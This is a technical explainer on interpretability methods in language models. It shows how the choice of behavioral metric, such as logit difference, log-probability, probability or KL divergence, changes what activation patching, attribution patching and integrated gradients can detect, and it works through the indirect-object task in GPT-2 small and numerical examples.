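# How the choice of behavioral metric determines what attribution methods can detect

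## What does an attribution method measure, and what is a behavioral metric?

An attribution method explains a neural network's output by scoring each possible cause of it. The causes may be training examples, internal parts of the network, or parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to these three kinds of cause as three versions of one problem. The methods for all three use the same few techniques: changing a cause and observing the output, taking gradients, and fitting linear approximations.

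An attribution method measures how much a cause raised or lowered a single number, called the behavioral metric. A language model outputs a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so a researcher first has to reduce those scores to one number. The metric may be the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, or the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's. A component can have a large effect on one of these metrics and none on another, so they are not interchangeable.

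### From activations to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each token position has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this vector and add their results to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given prompt. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

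After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives one raw score, or logit, z(t) for every token t. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp z(t) / Σᵤ exp z(u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Up to the rescaling step, each component simply adds its own contribution to each logit. Softmax ends this additivity, because every probability depends on all the logits at once.

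### The indirect-object task

Much of the research on metrics uses one small task, in which a model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. In the last step, three *name mover heads* attend from the final position to an earlier name and copy it to the output. Four *S-inhibition heads* make them attend less to the repeated name, the subject "John".

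Two further heads, the *negative name mover heads*, attend to names as the name movers do, but work against the answer by lowering the logit of the name they find. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later studied one of the two, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head lowers that token's logit. This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect, and it improves the model's predictions overall. An account of how the model works is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the negative heads.

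GPT-2 small's measured performance on the task depends on the metric. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92% accuracy, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. Different prompts may explain part of the spread in accuracy, but the 99.3% and 49% figures come from the same model on the same prompts.

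### The metrics

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a metric as any function that takes the full list of logits and returns one number. In the table below, r is the right token ("Mary"), w is a chosen wrong token ("John"), q is the model's output distribution on the unaltered prompt, and logarithms are natural. The last column gives each metric's value for an imaginary prompt that matches the averages reported by Wang and colleagues, where "Mary" has probability 0.49 and a logit 3.56 above that of "John".

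| Metric | Formula | Value on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z(r) | Not fixed by the probabilities |
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | 3.56 |
| Log-probability | log p(r) = z(r) − log Σₜ exp z(t) | −0.71 |
| Cross-entropy loss | −log p(r) | 0.71 |
| Log-odds | log [p(r) / (1 − p(r))] | −0.04 |
| Probability | p(r) | 0.49 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | Σₜ q(t) log [q(t) / p(t)] | 0 |
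| Accuracy | 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | 1, unless one other token exceeds 0.49 |

The logit difference equals the difference of the two log-probabilities, since the term log Σₜ exp z(t) is the same for both tokens and cancels. In the example, the logit difference is 3.56, so "Mary" is exp 3.56, or about 35, times as likely as "John". The log-odds of "Mary" against all other tokens combined are close to zero. The two metrics differ because "John" has a probability of only 0.014, and about half of the probability lies on tokens that the logit difference leaves out.

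KL divergence can be computed without choosing a right or wrong token. It measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from its distribution on the unaltered prompt, and it is zero only if the two are identical. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recommends it partly because it applies to any next-token task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also argues for it on questions with several acceptable answers, where no single pair of tokens captures success.

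### Activation patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change it and see what happens to the metric. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one prompt to another. A clean prompt elicits the behavior, and a corrupted prompt differs from it in one respect. For the example above, the corrupted prompt could be "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", for which the right answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

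1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its saved clean value. Record the metric again.

The change between the second and third runs is the component's effect. When the metric is logit difference, researchers usually divide this change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes as standard. If the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after the patch, the component scores 0.5. Researchers must repeat the third run for every other component.

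The corrupted prompt limits what patching can find. Both prompts above are English sentences about two people and a shop, so components that detect those facts behave the same way in both runs and score zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". That leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely, and lets patching also find components that detect the repetition.

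Patching can run in two directions. The steps above describe *denoising*, which puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show that the two can disagree. Suppose component C responds only if both A and B are active. Noising either A or B breaks the circuit, but denoising A alone does not restore the behavior because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either A or B restores the behavior, but noising just one leaves the behavior intact because the other suffices.

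GPT-2 small has this second kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. A different metric would not help if the output itself hardly changes.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using a gradient to estimate all the effects at once.

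Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a + δ its activation in the run that supplies it. With everything else fixed, the metric M is a function of this activation, and the exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

A Taylor expansion around a gives

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. In other words, it multiplies each number's change by the slope of the metric at the starting point, and adds up the products. For noising, the starting point is the clean run; for denoising, it is the corrupted run.

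Attribution patching saves compute by using backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass from the metric gives every component's gradient. Each score then takes only a few multiplications. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at every position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates that it uses roughly 30,000 times less compute.

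Dropping these terms introduces error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of this error comes from nonlinearity in the network downstream of the patched component, and little from the component's own activation function. H describes the curvature of the path from the activation to the final number, so it includes any curvature that the metric adds. Nanda found that the estimate was good for the outputs of individual heads on the indirect-object task but poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a much larger change.

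### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers often want to identify the important connections between components as well as the important components. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behavior. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) to find circuits with little compute. An edge connects the output of one component, the sender, to the input of another, the receiver. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. EAP scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

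EAP recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC, an earlier method that uses exact patching. EAP's scores can give a useful ranking even when they are individually inaccurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Hanna and colleagues later proposed EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several inputs blended between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

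To check a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior survives. This is faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the metric, b the whole model's score on the clean prompt and b′ its score on the corrupted one. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores exactly as the model does. The behavioral metric thus enters twice, first when the method selects the components and again when the researcher judges the selection. Mueller and colleagues use logit difference in their benchmark but concede that no choice is perfect, and that "the metric defines the task".

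A good faithfulness score can also mislead. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a recovery of 87%. A simpler circuit without any negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model. It looked at least as good on this measure, but its incompleteness was easier to detect when the researchers disabled parts of both the circuit and the model. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can offset leaving out heads that raise it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that small, reasonable changes in how researchers measure faithfulness often alter the result significantly.

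### Blind metrics and blind gradients

An attribution method can give a score of zero to a component that affects the output, and this can happen in two ways.

In the first, which we call a *blind metric*, changing the component changes the output distribution but not the metric, so M(a + δ) = M(a). Suppose a head adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" in the example above. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.49 to 0.86, but the logit difference stays at 3.56. This may be useful to a researcher studying how the model chooses between the names, since it filters out heads that merely promote names in general, but it hides a major cause of the model saying "Mary" at all.

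In the second, M(a + δ) differs from M(a), but ∇M(a) · δ is zero or close to it, so the slope at the starting point does not reveal the change. This is a *blind gradient*. Kramár and colleagues found many cases in attention heads, where a softmax turns raw scores into attention weights. With the other scores fixed, one weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch moves the score from 10 to −10, the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but a linear estimate from the starting slope gives a fall of only 0.0009. The choice of metric can also cause a blind gradient at the output. KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every component, which is why Syed and colleagues avoided it.

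Exact activation patching distinguishes the two cases. If patching shows an effect that the gradient missed, a better estimate may recover it. If patching shows no effect either, a better estimate will not help, and the researcher has to try another metric to learn whether the component had no effect or the first metric could not detect its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend routinely computing several metrics, since each takes very little compute once the model has run.

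## How does the metric change the gradient that reaches the network?

A component inside a language model can change the metric only by changing the logits. The metric's gradient with respect to that component therefore has two factors: how the metric responds to the logits, and how the logits respond to the component. Switching the metric from probability to logit difference changes only the first factor.

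### A single vector at the output

Let z be the full list of logits and a the activation of some component. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to a, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. By the chain rule,

∇M(a) = Jᵀg, where g = ∂M/∂z.

The vector g has one entry per token: the rate at which the metric rises as that token's logit rises. Backpropagation starts with g and multiplies it by the derivatives of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. Attribution patching then multiplies the result by the change in activation, δ. Regrouping the product gives

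score = (Jᵀg) · δ = g · (Jδ).

Jδ is a linear approximation of how much the patch changes each logit. It depends on the model, the prompts and the component, but not on the metric. The score is the sum of these approximate changes, weighted by the entries of g. If a token's entry in g is zero, its logit doesn't contribute to any component's score, and if all the entries are zero, every component scores zero.

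J is too large to store for a whole model, so researchers run one backward pass for each metric they compare. If the g vectors of two metrics are multiples of each other, one pass is enough for both.

### The vector for each metric

The unit vector e_c has a 1 in the entry for token c and 0 everywhere else. As before, r is the right token, w a chosen wrong token, p the model's probabilities and q its probabilities on the clean prompt.

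For the logit of the correct token, g is e_r, and for the logit difference it is e_r − e_w. Neither vector depends on how confident the model is.

The log-probability is z(r) − log Σₜ exp z(t). The derivative of log Σₜ exp z(t) with respect to z(i) is exp z(i) / Σₜ exp z(t), which is p(i), so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is e_r − p. Raising the right token's logit increases the log-probability at the rate 1 − p(r), and raising any other token's logit decreases it at a rate equal to that token's probability. The gradient of cross-entropy loss is the same vector with the sign reversed.

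Probability and log-odds are both functions of p(r), so they need only one more step. For any differentiable function f of p(r), the vector is

g = f′(p(r)) · p(r) · (e_r − p).

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the case of probability, where f′ is 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, give the general rule for the losses used in fine-tuning. They describe the factor multiplying e_r − p as a gate because it controls only how much of the signal passes. For log-odds, f′ is 1/[p(r)(1 − p(r))], so the gate is 1/(1 − p(r)).

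Because q is fixed in the KL divergence from the clean output, only the term −Σₜ q(t) log p(t) can change. Each token contributes −q(t)(e_t − p) to the gradient with respect to the logits, and since the entries of q sum to one, these contributions add up to p − q. On the clean run p equals q, so this gradient is zero.

The last column of the table gives the entries of g for the example below, which has a three-token vocabulary.

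| Metric | Output gradient g | Entries for "Mary", "John" and the third token |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | e_r | 1, 0, 0 |
| Logit difference | e_r − e_w | 1, −1, 0 |
| Log-probability | e_r − p | 0.0244, −0.0179, −0.0066 |
| Probability | p(r)(e_r − p) | 0.0238, −0.0174, −0.0064 |
| Log-odds | (e_r − p) / (1 − p(r)) | 1, −0.7311, −0.2689 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | p − q | 0, 0, 0 |

The log-probability vector is closely related to the logit difference. Since the probabilities sum to one,

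e_r − p = Σₜ p(t)(e_r − e_t).

The right-hand side adds up the logit differences between the right token and every other token, each weighted by the other token's probability. These weights sum to 1 − p(r), so they shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of the right token. Log-odds divides the sum by 1 − p(r), which turns it into a weighted average. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, log-odds and logit difference would be the same metric.

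*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division keeps the length of the log-odds vector between 1 and √2, whatever the model's confidence, while the length of the cross-entropy vector is at most √2(1 − p(r)).

### A worked example

Suppose the logits on the clean prompt are 5 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for the third token. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so "Mary" has probability 0.976, "John" 0.018 and the third token 0.007. Component A adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and affects nothing else. Removing it changes the logits to 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the probability of "Mary" to 0.665.

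Assume also that the network between A and the logits is linear, so that Jδ is exactly (−3, 0, 0). Any error in the gradient estimate then comes only from the metric. For each metric, the estimated change is −3 times the first entry of g.

| Metric | With A | Without A | True change | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
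| Log-odds | 3.687 | 0.687 | −3 | −3 |
| Log-probability | −0.0247 | −0.4076 | −0.383 | −0.073 |
| Probability | 0.9756 | 0.6652 | −0.310 | −0.072 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.3095 | +0.310 | 0 |

The gradient is exact for the first three metrics. It underestimates the fall in log-probability by a factor of 5.2 and the fall in probability by a factor of 4.3, and it misses the rise in KL divergence completely. (KL divergence rises by almost the same amount as probability falls, but this is a coincidence.)

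The underestimates arise because the slope changes as A is removed. Log-probability changes by 0.024 for each unit of Mary's logit when A is in place, and by 0.335 when A is gone. A researcher who estimates the effect of restoring A from the damaged run would therefore overestimate it, predicting a rise of 1.004 in log-probability when the true rise is 0.383. The noising and denoising estimates for A differ by a factor of almost 14, even though the exact effects are equal and opposite.

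The gradient estimate for log-odds is exact here only because A acts on the right token's logit. Log-odds equals z(r) minus the logarithm of the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, so it is linear in z(r) but nonlinear in the other logits. If a different component lowers the logit of "John" by 3, removing it reduces the log-odds by 2.70, but the gradient estimate is a reduction of 2.19. The logit difference falls by 3, which matches its gradient estimate.

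Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar reason for preferring logit-based metrics. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the model. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Which metrics rank components alike

The vectors for log-probability, probability and log-odds all point in the direction e_r − p and differ only in length. On a single prompt, switching between these metrics multiplies every component's score by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change. In the example, switching from log-probability multiplies the scores by 41 for log-odds and by 0.976 for probability.

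Two more components show where the other metrics differ. Component B raises the logits of both names by 2, and component C lowers the logit of "John" by 1. The gradient predicts the following changes when each component is removed.

| Metric | A | B | C | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.073 | −0.013 | −0.018 | A, C, B |
| Probability | −0.072 | −0.013 | −0.017 | A, C, B |
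| Log-odds | −3.00 | −0.54 | −0.73 | A, C, B |
| Logit difference | −3 | 0 | −1 | A, C; B scores zero |
| Logit | −3 | −2 | 0 | A, B; C scores zero |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The logit difference assigns no attribution to B, just as it assigned none to the earlier head that promoted both names. The raw logit assigns none to C, because C works only by suppressing a competitor. Both B and C raise the probability of "Mary", so the metrics based on that probability detect both.

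The agreement is weaker with exact patching. Log-probability, probability and log-odds all rise with p(r), so on one prompt they still rank patches in the same order, from the largest decrease in p(r) to the largest increase. But when one patch raises p(r) and another lowers it, which effect is larger can depend on the metric. Starting from 0.90, a rise to 0.99 is smaller than a fall to 0.75 in probability (0.09 against 0.15), but larger in log-odds (2.40 against 1.10).

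The agreement also depends on taking the gradient at a single point. Lerma and Lucas compared heat maps that mark which parts of a picture raised an image classifier's score for a class. In their example, Grad-CAM, which uses one gradient at the input, gave almost the same map for probability as for log-probability. The maps differed for RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients along a path from a baseline image.

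In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found much larger differences in a language model. Nguyen used integrated gradients to score the tokens of 120 question prompts by their effect on generated answers of up to 16 tokens. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

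The last figure reflects disagreement between two metrics with parallel gradients because integrated gradients averages over a path on which p(r) changes. Compared with log-probability, probability gives more weight to the points where the model already favors the answer. Numerical error may also account for part of the disagreement. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and the selection can change abruptly along the path. Nguyen found that these changes caused large, unstable errors in integrated gradients.

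Averaging over prompts or tokens also breaks the agreement, because the vectors' lengths no longer cancel. The factor 1 − p(r), which separates log-probability from log-odds, is 0.024 in the worked example but would be 0.5 on a prompt where the model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.5. This matters because researchers seldom rank components on one prompt. Syed and colleagues, for example, always average each edge's score over a set of prompt pairs.

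### Logit metrics are linear only up to the final normalization

The worked example assumed a linear network so that the metric was the only source of error. In a real model, the matrix H of second derivatives, which governs the leading error of attribution patching, has two parts:

H = Jᵀ(∂²M/∂z²)J + Σₜ g(t)Hₜ

where Hₜ contains the second derivatives of token t's logit with respect to the activation. The first part is curvature that the metric adds, and it is zero for a logit or a logit difference. The second part is the network's own curvature, weighted by g. No choice of metric makes the network itself linear.

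Even the output of a last-layer component passes through one nonlinearity before it reaches the logits. GPT-2's final normalization layer, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. That standard deviation depends on every component's output, so each component also rescales what the others contribute. Suppose one component's output makes up half of the residual stream vector and points in the same direction as the rest. Removing that output halves the vector, but LayerNorm scales the vector back up, so the logits don't change.

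Researchers often avoid the problem by treating the standard deviation as a constant, which makes each logit an exact sum of contributions from the components. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for a model trained on the board game Othello. In the case just described, however, this calculation would credit the component with half of each logit (ignoring LayerNorm's constant offset), even though removing the component changes nothing.

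Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They compared the constant-scale estimate of each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the true effect. The average error was 49% of the average effect. After they replaced every LayerNorm with a fixed linear scaling and fine-tuned the model, the error was 0%. These figures are for a single logit. The error may be smaller for a logit difference, because any error common to both tokens cancels.

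The final normalization layer preserves the gradient's direction fairly well. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined the gradient of the logit difference at the last state before this layer. When a task used the same two answers throughout, this gradient pointed in almost exactly the same direction on every prompt, except in models such as Gemma-2, which also cap their logits.

For components in earlier layers, the final normalization is only a small part of the problem. Attribution patching accounts for changes in the standard deviation, because backpropagation includes its derivative, but that derivative is still a slope at one point. Baroni and colleagues expected removing LayerNorm to improve the estimates, but they found no improvement when they tested this on the residual stream with 480 indirect-object prompts and normalized logit difference as the metric. They concluded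 that other nonlinearities in the transformer probably limit the method.

Published error rates often combine errors from both kinds of curvature. Zhang and Wang used log-probability as their metric and looked at the five components with the largest true effects in each task. The average error of attribution patching was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. Because log-probability is curved, these figures do not show how much of the error a logit metric would have avoided.

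Using logit difference, which adds no curvature of its own, does not remove all of the error in attribution patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used this metric and still found large errors. Many of the errors on a given prompt had the same sign, and averaging over prompts did not remove them. On a factual-recall task, corrections learned from exact measurements on other prompts cut the error of the averaged scores by 75% to 79%, so most of that error was a consistent bias from the network.

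## Which attribution axioms hold for which metric?

Researchers rarely know the correct attribution scores for a network, so they often judge attribution methods by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable set of scores should have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the best-known axioms. It covers input features, such as pixels, but the same axioms apply to activations inside a network.

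### The axioms

Let F be the function to explain, x the input, and x′ a baseline in which the features are absent, such as a black image. For activation patching, the corrupted activations can serve as the baseline. The main axioms are:

- *Sensitivity*: if x and x′ differ in only one feature and F(x) differs from F(x′), that feature has a non-zero score.
- *Dummy*, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b): if F does not depend on a feature at all, that feature scores zero.
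- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function have the same scores.
- *Linearity*: the scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, as a function of one variable shows:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the function changes by 1, but its gradient at the input is 0, so x scores zero. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead gives a slope of 1 and a change in x of 2, which predicts twice the true effect.

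DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid flat regions by passing finite differences rather than gradients back through the layers. However, finite differences do not obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that either method can therefore give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which violates implementation invariance.

### Integrated gradients

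Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives a score of 1, which is the true effect. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

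Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

The completeness proof requires F to be reasonably smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that this is not enough. Its counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. The paper proves completeness for functions that are Lipschitz (their steepness is bounded) and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

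Completeness also guarantees sensitivity for integrated gradients. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives every unchanged feature a score of zero, so if only one feature changes, it must receive the whole difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that completeness does not guarantee sensitivity for every method, since some could give part of the total to features that did not change.

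### The axioms leave the metric open

These axioms all constrain the scores for a given function F but give no reason to choose one function over another, and researchers have chosen differently. Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit of a class. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, give log-probability as their example. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods for generally not distinguishing clearly between explaining logits and explaining probabilities.

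Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms for any of these functions, but the scores differ from one function to another. In the earlier example, A adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", B adds 2 to both names and C takes 1 from "John". Without these components, the logits of all three tokens are 0, so each token has a probability of one third. With this state as the baseline, and again assuming a linear network, integrated gradients gives the following scores.

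| Metric | A | B | C | Total | Metric before and after adding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 → 5 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 → 4 |
| Log-odds | 3.000 | 0.760 | 0.620 | 4.380 | −0.693 → 3.687 |
| Log-probability | 0.727 | 0.210 | 0.137 | 1.074 | −1.099 → −0.025 |
| Probability | 0.436 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.642 | 0.333 → 0.976 |
| KL divergence | −0.653 | −0.196 | −0.120 | −0.970 | 0.970 → 0 |

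Every row satisfies completeness, apart from rounding. For log-probability, B now ranks above C, but the plain gradient on the clean run ranked C above B. On that run, "John" is 2.7 times as likely as the third token, so suppressing "John" matters more than outscoring the third token. Near the baseline, the two are about equally likely, so B's larger effect on the logits matters more.

### Completeness: what the scores add up to

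The sum of the attribution scores has the same units and limits as the metric. Scores for a probability can add up to at most 1, however many components there are and however strongly they act, while scores for a logit difference have no such limit.

When the metric is KL divergence from the clean output, the total of the attribution scores measures how far the output moved, but not whether it moved towards or away from the right answer. Suppose the clean output gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each. One patch raises "Mary" to 0.75 and another lowers it to 0.25. Both patches raise the divergence from 0 to 0.144, so the scores have the same total. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rises by 1.10 with the first patch and falls by 1.10 with the second.

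Completeness limits the sum of the scores but not their individual sizes. Suppose two heads add 10 and −10 to the logit of "Mary", and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 with or without them. The probability stays at 0.5 along the path, where its slope with respect to the logit is 0.25, so the heads score 2.5 and −2.5 even though no probability can change by more than 1.

Salek and Enguehard regard such cancellation as a defect. They propose an extra axiom under which the absolute values of the scores must add up to the absolute change in F, and they argue that paths avoiding steep regions satisfy it. But no path can satisfy it for every function. The function x₁ − x₂ has the same value at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the axiom would require both features to score zero, yet every path between these points gives them scores of 1 and −1. The axiom also suits language models poorly, because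 some heads, such as the negative name mover heads, counteract others.

Cancellation can also happen along the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, used logits to explain the predictions of three image classifiers on 2,500 images. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. By completeness, the scores from the second stretch, where the logit is nearly flat, add up to only 10% of the change. Yet the vector of those scores was on average 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as the vector from the first stretch, because the individual gradients remained sizable but mostly canceled out. The scores from the second stretch were also noisier and predicted the effect of removing pixels less well.

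This is an argument for using probability as the metric. As Miglani and colleagues note, softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by p(1 − p), which shrinks the gradient along the flat stretch only if p is close to 1 there. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports the argument with a test on image classifiers, in which switching from probability to the raw logit worsened the method's evaluation score in all nine combinations of dataset and model. However, these results concern raw logits, not logit differences.

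Some researchers doubt that attributions should be complete. A commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that applies the axioms to hidden layers, raised this objection and saw no sensible way to achieve completeness. Another commenter replied that scores without some bound hardly count as attributions.

Exact activation patching does not generally satisfy completeness either. Removing A, B and C one at a time from the example lowers the probability of "Mary" by 0.310, 0.039 and 0.029. These effects add up to 0.379, but removing all three together lowers it by 0.642. For the logit difference, the separate effects of 3, 0 and 1 add up to the joint effect of 4. Patching is complete in that case because both the metric and the network are linear here.

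### Sensitivity and dummy: which causes score zero

Plain gradients, which attribution patching uses, violate sensitivity wherever the metric is exactly flat. KL divergence is flat on the clean run, and accuracy is flat everywhere except at ties. Integrated gradients fixes this for KL divergence but not for accuracy. Accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 with zero gradient on either side of the jump, so the integral is still zero and completeness fails too.

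Probability and log-probability flatten out but never become completely flat, so they pass the sensitivity test, which requires only a non-zero score. They pass even though the gradient estimate for A's effect on probability was more than four times too small. Completeness is stricter because it also checks the size of the effect.

Logit and logit difference add no flat regions of their own, but they do not guarantee sensitivity. The flat region in the ReLU example comes from the network itself, so it would remain if f were a logit.

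The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any component that has no effect on the metric, so B must score zero for the logit difference and C must score zero for the logit of "Mary". In a real transformer, the final normalization layer means that few components have exactly zero effect on either metric.

### Linearity: when scores for one metric give scores for another

Linearity means that the scores for a logit difference are the right answer's logit scores minus the wrong answer's. B scores 2 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", so it scores 0 for the difference. A researcher with logit scores for every candidate answer can therefore compare any two answers without rerunning the method, as long as the path stays the same.

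Probability is not a weighted sum of logits, so no such shortcut exists. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) writes out integrated gradients for a single softmax output, in that case an attention weight. For a token's probability, a component that adds c(t) to the logit of each token t receives the score

∫₀¹ p(r) [c(r) − Σₜ p(t)c(t)] dα.

The probabilities in this formula depend on all the components, so each component's score depends on the others. A scores 0.436 when B and C change along with it, 0.310 when they stay present throughout, and 0.576 when they stay absent. With the logit difference as the metric, A scores 3 in all three cases.

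With q fixed, only the term −Σₜ q(t) log p(t) in the KL divergence can change. If an attribution method satisfies linearity, its KL scores are therefore the negative q-weighted sum of its log-probability scores for every token. Linearity does not give KL scores from logit scores, because each log-probability contains the nonlinear term log Σₜ exp z(t).

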